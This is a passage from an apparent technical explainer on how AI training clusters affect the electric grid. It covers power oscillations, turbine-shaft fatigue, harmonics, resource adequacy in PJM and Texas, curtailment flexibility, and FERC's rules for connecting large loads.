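For the 75 MW example, D is 0.8, and the first three waves have amplitudes of 28 MW at 0.4 Hz, 23 MW at 0.8 Hz and 15 MW at 1.2 Hz. A cluster can therefore excite a natural frequency well above its step rate.

### The danger to turbine shafts

Engineers at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-funded research body, simulated a load that swings by 142 MW near a thermal power plant (Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi, 2026, *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation*). A quarter of the swing, 35.5 MW, reached the generator. That is only 4% of the machine's rating, but at 15.71 Hz, the shaft's twisting frequency, the shaft amplified it about 26 times, to 104% of rated torque. On a larger nuclear unit, the amplification factor was about 12. At 6 Hz, away from the twisting frequency, the factor was about 1 on both machines, meaning almost no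 amplification.

The damage would come from metal fatigue, in which small, repeated stresses eventually crack a part. At 15.71 Hz, a shaft twists back and forth 1.36 million times a day. According to EPRI, damping is hard to estimate, and with 1% damping the thermal unit's factor falls from 26 to 16.

The slow training cycle is unlikely to do this by itself. The 0.4 Hz cycle reaches 15.7 Hz only at its 39th harmonic, whose amplitude is at most 1.2 MW. Scaled from EPRI's thermal case, the resulting torque is about 1% of the shaft's rating. The risk to the shaft depends instead on faster fluctuations within a training step. Mughees and colleagues argue that communication every 25 to 50 milliseconds would produce such fluctuations at 20 to 40 Hz, but most of the energy in the waveform published by Choukse and colleagues is at much lower frequencies. Judging the danger to a particular plant requires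 measuring how much a real cluster's power draw swings at the frequencies at which that plant's shaft naturally twists.

### What engineers have observed

NERC cites real oscillations as well as modeled ones. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations" as one reason for the alert NERC issued in May, but doesn't give their sites, frequencies or sizes. Three published cases are more detailed and have different causes.

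The closest match to the power swings of a training cycle comes from Virginia. In July 2025, just after a line outage, power on another Dominion line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW at 0.4 Hz, setting off overload alarms. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swing, which looked like grid instability, to a data center rated at 100 MW and found the same pattern in its load before the outage. The outage had only pushed the whole swing onto one line. Generators at the nearest power plant, a 700 MW facility, showed no relevant response because the network beyond that line divided the swing among many paths.

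Over about a year, the site's load cycled at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4 Hz at different times, each for at least several days. Successive training jobs with different step times would produce this pattern, and the waves at two and three times 0.4 Hz are also consistent with training. But the engineers do not identify the workload, so the link to AI training is an inference.

Another Dominion case involved voltage oscillations unrelated to a computing cycle. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2025) describes a summer night when staff at three substations saw lights flicker. Four hydroelectric units had just gone offline, weakening the local grid. The voltage then oscillated for about two hours and settled shortly after a voltage-control device began absorbing reactive power. The paper attributes the oscillations to interaction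 between the data center's power electronics and the grid.

The largest documented swing came from a Texas cryptocurrency mine. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum et al., 2026) reports that the mine's power demand oscillated by 50 MW at about 23 Hz in October 2024. The usual grid monitor, which reports 30 times a second, showed 25 MW at 7.5 Hz, which would have led a utility relying on it to look for the wrong problem. Reports at that rate cannot represent anything faster than 15 Hz, so the oscillation appeared slower than it was, and the monitor's filters removed half its amplitude.

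Simulations cover conditions that this record does not. Mughees and colleagues modeled a 1 GW data center and reduced the strength of the surrounding grid to a third of its original level. The damping ratio of the site's main voltage oscillation fell from 0.227 to 0.150, but the site stayed stable in every case that met the model's operating limits. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) presents a method for finding where on a grid a cluster would do the most harm, and describes earlier work on the subject as scarce.

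In January 2019, a faulty gas-fired unit at a Florida power plant caused a forced oscillation on this scale. The driving force was about 200 MW, and the oscillation stopped only when the unit came off the grid. It did no serious damage. Three clusters like the one in the 100,000-chip example could supply a similar driving force if their power swings matched in both frequency and timing. This would happen only by chance if the clusters were running separate jobs, but a single job spread over several sites would synchronize their swings by design.

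### How much swing utilities will accept

Chatterjee and colleagues collected four proposed limits:

| Utility or grid operator | Proposed limit on swings |
|---|---|
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW peak to peak, at any frequency above 0.1 Hz |
| ERCOT, Texas | No repeated change of more than 10 MW within 5 seconds |
| PSEG Long Island | 10 MW in any narrow band from 1 to 5 Hz; 3.5 MW in any narrow band from 5 to 55 Hz |
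| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kW per tenth of a second; ±160 kW for faster oscillations below 60 Hz |

A 75 MW swing is three times the first limit and more than seven times ERCOT's. Alberta's operator may adjust its figures after studying a site, but 22 chips that each cut their power draw by 750 W in the same tenth of a second would exceed the first of those figures as written.

Enforcement needs better measuring instruments, as the Texas mine shows. In its May alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks transmission owners to install fault recorders at these sites. It also asks planners to collect each site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute, which is a poor unit for a load that drops and recovers within a second.

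### Ways to smooth the load

Removing the cause would mean training in a less synchronous way. Methods exist in which chips do not wait for one another, but they can make the model less accurate or slower to train. Developers have mostly kept the synchronous cycle and smoothed the power instead. Choukse and colleagues rate three ways of doing so:

| Remedy | Energy use | Cost | Ability to meet the tightest limits | Dependence on the AI developer |
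|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | High | Medium | High | High |
| Chip-level smoothing | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Storage in the rack | Low | High | High | Low |

Dummy computation gives waiting chips pointless arithmetic to do. The system that Choukse and colleagues built checks each chip's activity every millisecond and starts multiplying matrices when activity drops. It slows the real job by less than 5%, but it ties up ordinary processors, and a crash in the dummy job can bring down the training run. Engineers at the 83,000-chip cluster chose a simpler design, in which the filler runs all the time and backs off when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the real job needs the chip. This filler can draw nearly 800 W per chip and slows the real job by less than 3%. On a cluster-wide training job, it removed the pulses completely. This is the strongest evidence so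 far that an operator can solve the problem at scale with existing hardware, though the method wastes electricity.

NVIDIA's GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets how quickly power may rise and fall, a floor below which it may not drop during a job, and how long the chip holds that floor after work stops. Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their measured waveform and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. For a job that averages 100 MW, that is an extra 92 gigawatt-hours a year.

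The feature also cannot eliminate swings, because the floor cannot go above 90% of a chip's rated power and brief peaks can reach 110%. Power can therefore still vary by at least 20% of the rated level. In the 100,000-chip example this is about 20 MW, which is within American Transmission Company's limit but twice what ERCOT proposes.

The companies disagree about how long the feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues, who include NVIDIA staff, describe its expected lifetime as reasonable compared with a chip's usual five years. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives a figure of one to two years, depending on use. NVIDIA sells the chips and Oracle was presenting its own software alternative, so field data from long training runs would be better evidence than either estimate.

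Capacitors or batteries in the rack waste much less energy. They charge while the chips wait and discharge while the chips compute. In the example, each chip averages 850 W over the cycle, so storage must absorb 600 W per chip for half a second, or 300 joules. For the whole cluster that is only 8 kilowatt-hours. The end of a job needs far more storage because power falls by 75 MW and stays down. Spreading that fall evenly over ten minutes takes 6,250 kilowatt-hours, 750 times as much. Choukse and colleagues conclude that rack storage should handle the cycle and the chips' own controls should handle the start and end of a job.

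Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes next-generation hardware that already combines these methods, using a power cap, energy storage in the rack and deliberate power burning for different phases of a workload. *EasyRider* (2026), a research design, adds a filter and storage to the rack, without software changes or wasted energy. Its prototype handled only 10 kW, about a fifth of the power of one rack in the 83,000-chip cluster and a twentieth of the power of one of the newest Nvidia racks.

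A large battery for the whole site can cover the long ramps, but the transformers and backup supplies between the battery and the chips are still exposed to every swing. The battery also has to be at the right charge beforehand, because a full one cannot absorb the surplus when a job stops. Mughees and colleagues therefore recommend preparing storage before a planned change in load, which requires the training software to share its schedule with the power controls.

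### Harmonics and their limits

Another complaint is that data centers distort the power their neighbors receive. It concerns harmonics, which are much faster than the swings above, so smoothing those swings does not settle it. Ideally, grid voltage follows a smooth 60 Hz wave. Equipment that draws current in uneven pulses adds smaller waves at multiples of 60 Hz, such as 180, 300 and 420 Hz. These harmonics make motors and transformers run hot and can shorten their lives.

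Total harmonic distortion (THD) expresses their combined size as a share of the main wave:

THD = √(V₂² + V₃² + V₄² + …) ÷ V₁

V₁ is the voltage at 60 Hz, and V₂, V₃ and so on are the voltages at 120 Hz, 180 Hz and higher multiples of 60 Hz. A 120-volt supply with 6 volts at 300 Hz and 4 volts at 420 Hz has a THD of √(36 + 16) ÷ 120, or 6%.

The usual American benchmark is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 519-2022. Its voltage limits become stricter as the voltage of the network rises:

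| Network voltage | Any single harmonic | THD |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 kV | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| Above 1 kV, up to 69 kV | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Above 69 kV, up to 161 kV | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Above 161 kV | 1.0% | 1.5% |

According to *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026), the utility is responsible for limiting voltage distortion, and the customer is responsible for limiting distortion in the current it draws. Both limits apply at the point where the customer's equipment connects to the shared network.

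It is hard to establish how much distortion data centers add. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) states that their power electronics greatly distort the wave and inject "rich harmonics" into the grid, but modern server power supplies contain circuits that prevent much of this. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) cites a 1 kW reference design whose current has a total harmonic distortion of 1.4% at full load and roughly 2 to 7% at a third to half load. By comparison, in the same paper's measurements of a building's main supply, the 300 Hz harmonic alone was 13% of the 60 Hz current. However, one reference design cannot represent a whole site, where backup supplies and cooling drives also produce harmonics.

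### Do data centers distort household power?

The public dispute began with a Bloomberg investigation of December 27, 2024, *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse*, by Leonardo Nicoletti, Naureen Malik and Andre Tartar. It used sensors from Whisker Labs, whose plug-in device monitors home wiring for faults that could start a fire. heise online's *AI energy hunger* reports that the investigation drew on about 770,000 sensors, with readings from February to October 2024. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of a major data center, and about 3.7 million people lived in the most affected areas.

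According to CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024), 1.7% of sensors in the average county recorded harmonic distortion above 8%, the IEEE limit for low-voltage networks. The share was about four times as high in Loudoun County, Virginia.

ComEd, the utility that serves Chicago, rejected the findings. In a statement that CBS News published, ComEd said that the power industry does not recognize many of Whisker Labs' metrics and that Whisker Labs had refused to share its method or original data. ComEd also questioned what sensors inside homes can measure.

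The IEEE limits apply where a customer connects to the network, but a sensor in a wall socket also picks up distortion from appliances in that home and neighboring ones. A reading above 8% at the socket therefore doesn't show that the utility has broken the standard, let alone that a data center caused the distortion.

Distance is also weak evidence, because data centers cluster around large cities, where many homes would be within 20 miles of one by chance. A fair comparison would require the share of all homes that are that close, or a set of similar neighborhoods without data centers. Loudoun's rate is more suggestive because it is so high and the county has so many data centers, but Loudoun differs from the average county in other ways too. ComEd's rejection of the data doesn't show that harmonic distortion on its network is low. Utilities could answer the charge by publishing harmonic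 measurements from substations near data centers.

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026) later tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Certificates without Electrons?* by comparing power quality near data centers with power quality in similar areas elsewhere, before and after companies released large language models. They estimate that AI activity worsened local power quality by the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 extra outage a year, but improved it near data centers with their own generation. They repeated the analysis with random dates and locations to check that the result was not due to chance.

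This design is better than a map of distances, but release dates only roughly indicate what was running. Training ends before a release, inference may happen elsewhere, and the researchers could verify training information for only four models. The models they studied include GPT-3, from 2020, when clusters were far smaller, so a large regional effect is harder to believe. An effect measured in outages is also weak evidence about harmonics.

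*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, from November 2026, found no published measurement of how much current a server power supply produces at each harmonic. The load loss of July 22, 2026 could help test whether Virginia's data centers distort nearby household power. If they do, distortion in Loudoun homes should have fallen when the data centers' load left the grid and risen again as it returned within half an hour. Capacitor banks switched off in the same minutes, which can also change harmonic levels, so an analyst would need substation records as well as the household readings.

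## Is there enough power for these clusters, and can they use less when supply is short?

Even a cluster that stays connected and draws steady power needs enough generation to supply it on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year. Planners use the term "resource adequacy" for having enough generation, plus agreed cuts by customers, to meet the highest load they expect. NERC rates both PJM and Texas as high-risk from 2029 if the data centers in their forecasts are built. Many of those data centers may never be built, though, and PJM's expected shortages would total only about ten hours a year. Clusters that could use much less power during those hours would remove a good part of the problem.

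### One day in ten years

Most North American planners apply the same test. Synapse Energy Economics, a consultancy, gives it as outages on no more than 0.1 days per year, or one day in ten years. A planner simulates a future year many times over, with different weather and different plant breakdowns each time, and counts the days on which supply falls short. The result is the loss of load expectation (LOLE):

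LOLE = days with a shortfall in all simulated years ÷ number of simulated years

If 1,000 simulated years contain 590 days with a shortfall, the LOLE is 0.59, nearly six times the limit. The test doesn't measure how large or long a shortfall is. A day when the grid is 50 MW short for one hour counts the same as a day when it is 10,000 MW short for six hours. NERC therefore also estimates the hours of shortfall per year and the share of energy that customers would go without.

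In a shortfall of this kind, operators usually cut off blocks of customers in turn. Few power outages result from such shortfalls, and local distribution networks account for 80% of the interruptions that customers experience.

### Two warnings and their assumptions

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), published in January, expects summer peak demand in North America to rise by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of new data centers. It finds adequacy problems in 13 of 23 areas. In PJM the risk rises steeply within two years:

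| PJM | 2027 | 2029 | NERC's high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hours of shortfall per year | 0.61 | 9.97 | 2.4 |
| Share of energy not supplied | 0.00035% | 0.00655% | 0.002% |

The energy shortfall in 2029 is 67,581 MWh over 9.97 hours, an average gap of about 6,800 MW, or the output of seven large reactors. The risk is greatest on winter mornings and evenings, when cold can freeze equipment and interrupt fuel supplies.

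NERC took its load figures from utilities and grid operators in July 2025. It assumed that plants well into development would open on schedule and that old plants would close on the dates their owners had proposed. It left out most of the plants that grid operators have since fast-tracked, including 11,000 MW of proposals in PJM. The omission makes a large difference in some regions. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, would no longer miss its reserve target if its fast-tracked plants opened as planned. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that reviewed the assessment, also notes that NERC's generation forecasts look lower than other forecasts.

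The second warning came in September 2026. The Pennsylvania PUC, the state's utility commission, had hired Synapse to model PJM's grid under three sets of assumptions:

| Scenario | Assumptions | LOLE in 2030 (days per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | PJM's 2026 load forecast, no new policies, gradually improving supply | 0.59 |
| High Load and Low Supply | More data centers still, constrained supply | 13.20 |
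| No New Data Centers | No more data centers after 2026 | Below 0.1 |

The worst case is "over 100 times worse" than PJM's criterion, and The Express' *Study warns of electricity shortages* (2026) opened with more than 13 days a year of rolling blackouts. That number is not a realistic forecast, because the scenario has data centers in PJM adding more than 200 TWh of demand between 2029 and 2030. That is more than all US data centers used in 2024, and about three times the IEA's figure for worldwide growth in data center demand in 2025.

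The scenario also assumes that load will grow regardless of supply. Growth is more likely to slow, because utilities are unlikely to keep connecting customers they cannot supply. Wilden (2026) reports in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas to have no matching generation by 2030.

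The reference case is more worrying because its assumptions are ordinary. Its results point in the same direction as NERC's, but the two are not independent because both take their load figures from PJM's forecasts.

PJM has already failed to buy enough supply to meet its reliability standard, which limits expected outages to one day in ten years. In its capacity auctions, power plants commit to being available in a future year, and customers commit to cutting their use if needed. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short of the standard, the second in a row to miss it, even though the price reached its cap of $325 per megawatt-day. MyChesCo's *PJM Capacity Auction Leaves 6,831-MW Reliability Gap* reports that PJM would still have a reserve margin of 14.7% above expected peak load. But PJM bases the auction's target on a load forecast, so the size of the gap depends on whether the expected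 data centers are built.

### Requests that may never become load

A developer planning one 500 MW site can request power from five utilities and take the best offer. Each utility adds 500 MW to its queue, so the five queues together show 2,500 MW. Pennsylvania's consumer advocate, Darryl Lawrence, told Spotlight PA (2026) that developers are "obviously shopping numerous sites", some of them outside PJM.

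The queues are now too large to take literally. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster connections for data centers, collected the companies' own figures in a brief (IFP, 2026). Dominion has about 70 GW of requests, nearly three times its record load of 24 GW. American Electric Power (AEP), a utility group based in Ohio, has about 190 GW. Together they have about 260 GW, more than NERC expects the whole continent's summer peak to grow in ten years.

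AEP expects only a third of its queue, 63 GW, to come online by 2030, with 89% of that tied to data centers. Even 63 GW looks high, because PJM, which covers much of AEP's territory, expects its entire load to grow by a little over 30 GW between 2024 and 2030. AEP also serves parts of Texas and other states outside PJM, but those areas would have to take a very large share of the 63 GW to explain the difference.

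To get from a queue to a forecast, a planner has to discount each request:

expected load = power requested × chance that the site gets built × share of the request it uses

Official forecasts do not count an inflated queue of power requests in full. If a 1,000 MW request has a 40% chance of being built, and the customer will use half of it, it adds 200 MW to the forecast. ERCOT does something similar. It cuts new data centers' requested load by almost half, because existing sites used far less than they requested in their early operation, and it drops most projects that have no contract for transmission service. NERC likewise says that projects must be past the speculative stage before forecasters count them.

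Analysts disagree about how inflated demand forecasts remain after discounting. Enverus, an energy analysis firm, expects PJM's peak demand to grow about half as much as PJM forecasts, and the two forecasts differ most over the next five years. *The Risk of Overreaction to Grid Reliability Concerns in Pennsylvania* (2026), from the Ohio River Valley Institute, a think tank, relies on the Enverus forecast and argues that building for demand that never comes would be expensive. A gas plant that opened in Ohio in 2023 cost $907 per kilowatt, and one just announced in Pennsylvania will cost $3,467.

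The institute also argues that PJM's reserve margin protects against error. This argument is less convincing, because the margin exists to cover breakdowns and extreme weather, and Synapse's simulations already include the supply that provides it.

Recent consumption partly supports the skeptics. Pennsylvania's electricity use stayed roughly flat in 2025 while projections rose sharply, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *PUC Power Outlook Highlights Changing Electricity Demand* (2026). A 2025 state law directs the commission to investigate the data and methods behind the load forecasts that utilities send to PJM, according to Searfoorce (2026), a member of the commission's staff.

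But forecasts have also been too low. NERC projected ten-year demand growth of 55 GW in 2022, 80 GW in 2023, 132 GW in 2024 and 224 GW in 2025. The latest figure may be too high, but the early ones were very likely too low. NERC also reports that some near-term projects in both PJM and ERCOT have slowed down or failed since mid-2025, while requests for later years have kept rising. This suggests that the shortages forecast for 2029 are more likely to be delayed than avoided.

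### The heat waves of July 2026

Without curtailment, PJM's customers would have used 168,158 MW on July 2, an all-time record, according to *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026). Actual load peaked at 162,713 MW.

Before the summer, PJM had studied a peak of 169,128 MW and found "no reliability concerns". The load came within 1,000 MW of that level, and no customers lost power, but PJM needed a good deal of help. Plants with a combined 18,100 MW had broken down, against a usual 12,800 MW for the season. Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, lists what made up the difference:

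- PJM called on demand response, customers whom it pays to cut their use, and expected about 6,113 MW from them.
- With federal permission, plants ran beyond the limits in their environmental permits, which PJM estimated was worth 3,250 MW.
- PJM cut exports to its neighbors, and for part of July 3 and 4 it was a net importer.

PJM also warned large customers in three zones, including Dominion's, that it might use its emergency authority to order them onto backup generators, but it never did. A second heat wave, in mid-July, was easier to manage. Load peaked at 159,021 MW, and PJM could send 6,000 MW to the Midwest throughout.

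The record was only 1.6% above the previous one, set in August 2006, so new load alone does not explain the strain. Many power plants failed on the day PJM's demand peaked. Plants can fail with or without data centers, but each gigawatt of new load leaves less spare capacity to cover the failures.

The 6,113 MW figure is also uncertain because it is what the companies that manage demand response said they could deliver. Their meter data were not due until September.

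### How much load fits if it can step aside

Grids are built for a few extreme hours and have spare capacity in most others. Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) how much new load could use that spare capacity. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which cover about 95% of US peak load, and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the area's past seasonal peak, the new load had to give way:

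curtailment in an hour = existing load + new load − past peak (or zero, if that is negative)

The curtailment rate is the sum of these amounts over a year, divided by the energy the new load would have used without interruption. For example, a new load of 5 GW would use 43,800 GWh in a year. If the grid's past peak is 100 GW and existing load exceeds 95 GW for 80 hours, by 1.4 GW on average, the new load's use falls by 112 GWh, or about 0.26%.

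The national results were large:

| Curtailment rate | New load that fits (GW) | Hours per year with some curtailment | Average length of an episode (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 |

Most of these hours require only a partial cut. A rate of 0.25% equals 22 hours of complete shutdown per year. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of about a quarter of the new load.

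Although that figure is an average, the formula requires the new load to fall to zero whenever existing load reaches its past peak. A cluster that can cut its power use by only a quarter therefore could not be added on these terms, because no generating capacity would be available for the other three quarters at the peak. Such hours do occur, as in July 2026, when demand from PJM's customers passed the old record.

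The estimate also leaves out transmission limits, treating each area as if power could flow freely within it. Norris and colleagues present it as a first approximation. On July 2, PJM had to deploy all its demand response at once in the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion zones because the lines there were under strain, and a spare gigawatt in Illinois would not have helped much in Loudoun County.

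Episodes can last much longer than two hours. PJM's first demand-response calls ran for eight hours on July 2 and nine on July 3. The method also assumes that a grid that once met a given peak can do so again, although plants close and break down. PJM's auctions have fallen thousands of megawatts short, so part of the spare capacity in the historical data may already be gone.

These objections lower the 76 GW figure, perhaps by a lot, but the finding that shortages take up few hours still holds. Texas already plans on that basis. ERCOT counts 53.1 GW of demand response toward its 2030 supply, largely because state law now lets it curtail new large loads in an emergency. Its reserve margin for that year is 29.9%, against a target of 13.8%, but that depends on those customers switching off.

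### Field trials and contracts

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) describes the best-documented trial. Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centers' power use, ran the trial in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. The team sorted computing jobs by how much delay their users would accept, and during a period of peak demand the software slowed or paused only the more flexible ones. The cluster's power use fell by 25% for three hours, and the jobs stayed within their agreed performance limits.

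The large production cluster described earlier draws 1,380 W per chip. At that rate, 256 chips would draw about 350 kW, and a 1 GW site draws nearly 3,000 times as much. The mix of jobs matters more than this difference in scale. A cloud data center with many customers always has some work that can wait, but in a frontier training run, slowing a quarter of the chips would hold back all of them.

CSIS's *Power Access for AI* describes a later demonstration on larger equipment, a 70 MW testbed where the data center developer Verrus and a national laboratory showed fast curtailment and a smooth switch to running without the grid. The computing equipment did not include AI chips, so the demonstration is better evidence about a site's power systems than about AI work. EPRI has brought Google, Oracle, NVIDIA and several utilities into a wider program of trials. Arushi Sharma Frank, who wrote the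 article, advises Emerald AI but acknowledges the main obstacle, which is that planners will not rely on flexibility they cannot verify.

In August 2025, Google announced demand-response agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority that cover machine-learning work. They followed a trial in Nebraska, where Google reduced such work during three grid events in 2024. The agreements are good evidence that an operator will accept an obligation to cut demand, but grid planners would learn more from metered reductions over many events, including some that last all afternoon.

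### Which computing can wait

Training is easy to interrupt in principle because it can resume from its last checkpoint. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses half an hour of work on average when it stops suddenly. PJM gives demand-response customers 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice, depending on the product. That is enough time to save a checkpoint just before stopping, so the run would lose almost nothing except the time spent idle. The cluster would still have to lower and restore its load gradually to avoid the abrupt changes that utilities are trying to limit.

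Slowing the whole run is another option. A chip's power falls faster than its speed, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage. If power varied with the cube of speed, a 25% cut in power would slow the work by only 9%. Real chips also use some power that does not depend on speed, so the actual slowdown would be larger.

Batch jobs, such as processing a large set of documents overnight, are easier still. Nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, and the operator can often stop one job without affecting another.

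Live inference is harder to cut back than other workloads because users expect a reply within seconds. An operator can send requests to a data center elsewhere or answer them with a smaller model. The other data center must have spare chips and enough power, which is less likely when heat covers a large region, as it did across much of the eastern United States in July.

AI servers' power use is shifting toward the work that is hardest to delay. Smith and colleagues project that training's share of this power will shrink, and their figures imply that training will account for only about 11% of all data center electricity by 2030. A cluster built mainly for training could still be far more flexible than the average data center.

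A site can also use batteries or generators to draw less from the grid without slowing its computers. Cutting a 1 GW site's draw by a quarter for eight hours takes 2,000 MWh of storage, far more than batteries sized to run servers for a few minutes can hold. Generators can run longer, but air permits restrict many of them to declared emergencies, and the largest AI sites increasingly have too few to carry their full load.

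### What an idle hour costs

AI chips are expensive and become outdated quickly, so owners want to run them all the time. Against that stands the chance of a faster connection, which some utilities and grid operators now offer to customers who agree to curtailment. A simple break-even calculation compares the two:

time saved needed to break even = share of computing given up each year × years of operation

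A site that gives up 0.5% of its computing over five years loses the equivalent of nine days of full operation. At 5%, it loses three months. An owner who would otherwise wait a year for power should accept either loss to connect sooner, provided the contract caps the hours of reduced use. The calculation treats every hour as equally valuable, so it makes the deal look better than it is for a company that is racing to finish a model or has promised customers uninterrupted service.

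Direct payments are a weaker incentive. PJM's capped auction price of $325 per megawatt-day comes to about $119,000 per megawatt per year. If a 1 GW site costs $40 billion and its owner writes it off over five years, each megawatt costs $8 million a year, or about $913 an hour. The payment would then cover 130 hours of complete shutdown, far more than the 17 hours for which PJM called on customers to cut their use on July 2 and 3. But it is only 1.5% of the site's annual cost, which gives the owner little reason to redesign a training system or risk a deadline.

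## Who decides whether a cluster may connect, and on what terms?

In the United States, several bodies must agree before a cluster can draw power, and none of them judges the project as a whole. The local utility designs the connection, the state utility commission approves the terms of sale, FERC regulates how the high-voltage network handles the request, and a town or county decides whether anyone may build on the land. The regional grid operator knows most about whether there will be enough power, but in 2026 FERC turned down two attempts to let PJM, one such operator, act on that knowledge.

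### One project, step by step

A hypothetical developer wants 500 MW in central Ohio, where AEP Ohio is the utility and PJM runs the regional grid. The order of the steps varies, and developers usually pursue several at once.

| Step | Who decides | Usual grounds for refusal, delay or extra terms | What the applicant discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Utility | No room on nearby lines; no control of the site | Location, megawatts by year, start date |
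| Load study | Utility, with a check by PJM | Overloaded lines, poor voltage, instability | Electrical data on the equipment and its behavior |
| Upgrades | Utility and PJM; a state board for major new lines | Cost, route, construction time | Changes in size or schedule |
| Service contract | Utility, on terms the state commission approves | Weak credit; refusal to guarantee payments | Finances and contracted capacity |
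| Land use | Town or county | Zoning, noise, water | Site plan, buildings, generators |
| Energization | Utility | Unfinished upgrades, failed tests | Test results, then meter data |

Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory, so AEP Ohio could not refuse the developer just because it did not want the business. It could say that the network did not yet have enough capacity, and in March 2023 it stopped signing new data center agreements in central Ohio for that reason. The pause lasted more than two years.

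The load study comes next. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the utilities that own the transmission lines in PJM receive the requests and study them by their own methods. PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC enforces, has no study provisions written for large loads. PJM mainly checks that a utility's planned local upgrades will "do no harm" to the wider network.

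Who pays for those upgrades depends on how the request is made. A supplier that asks PJM for new transmission service joins the same queue as new power plants and pays the full cost of upgrades that PJM would not otherwise need. But a utility that already takes service for its whole territory can add the cluster to its existing load, which is how retail customers ordinarily connect. The utility then plans the upgrades locally, and everyone in its transmission zone shares the cost in proportion to their demand at the zone's peak.

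Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative that itself pays transmission charges, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that average, a 500 MW cluster would require $600 million. If it joined a zone with a peak of 10,000 MW, its share of the new peak would be 500 ÷ 10,500, or 4.8%, so it would pay about $29 million and the zone's other customers would pay the remaining $571 million.

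This may not raise the neighbors' bills, because the cluster also takes over 4.8% of what the zone still owes on its existing network. Their bills rise only if the upgrades cost more per megawatt of new load than the existing network costs per megawatt of old load. In the example, the neighbors break even if the existing network costs $1.2 million per megawatt, or $12 billion in total. But if the utility builds the upgrades and the cluster never opens, the neighbors pay the full cost.

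### Why federal and state authorities both have a claim

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales, local distribution and power plants to the states. A large cluster involves both federal and state authority because it connects to the interstate network but usually buys its power at retail. For decades regulators treated factories, refineries and data centers as retail customers, and few were large enough for the division of authority to matter.

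On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a seldom-used power to put a proposal before FERC, directing it to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. The lawyers Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, set out the department's four arguments for federal jurisdiction:

- Connecting a load, like connecting a power plant, is a critical part of giving everyone open access to the transmission network.
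- Large-load connections directly affect wholesale rates, which FERC regulates.
- Federal rules on connection would leave the states' authority over retail sales and siting intact.
- A large load that asks to connect is asking for transmission service, which is already a federal matter.

The comparison with power plants is limited because a plant, once connected, sells power at wholesale under FERC's supervision, while a cluster buys it at retail under a state's. The argument from rates is stronger, because the cost of network upgrades goes straight into transmission charges that FERC must keep just and reasonable. But almost anything a large customer does affects wholesale prices somehow, so this argument needs a limit. The Supreme Court set one in 2016, when it confined this branch of FERC's authority to practices that directly affect the wholesale rate.

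FERC took a narrower position than the department's. In its June 2026 orders, it claimed exclusive authority over how transmission providers study requests to serve large loads, and over the rates and terms of the resulting transmission service. It left the states in charge of retail terms, who may sell to retail customers, and the siting and construction of the project. FERC wrote that, for now, it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of connecting large loads.

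### The first federal rules: co-location and the Southwest Power Pool

FERC had begun with the smaller question of how much grid service a co-located load should pay for. A co-located load is a customer physically connected on a power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid. An example would be a 500 MW cluster that takes 400 MW directly from the nuclear plant beside it.

On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for connecting clusters. It ordered PJM to offer three new services, listed in Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Interim service lets a customer draw power when the network has room, until the upgrades for full service are complete. Firm contract demand covers a fixed number of megawatts. Non-firm contract demand also has a fixed ceiling, but PJM can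 interrupt it.

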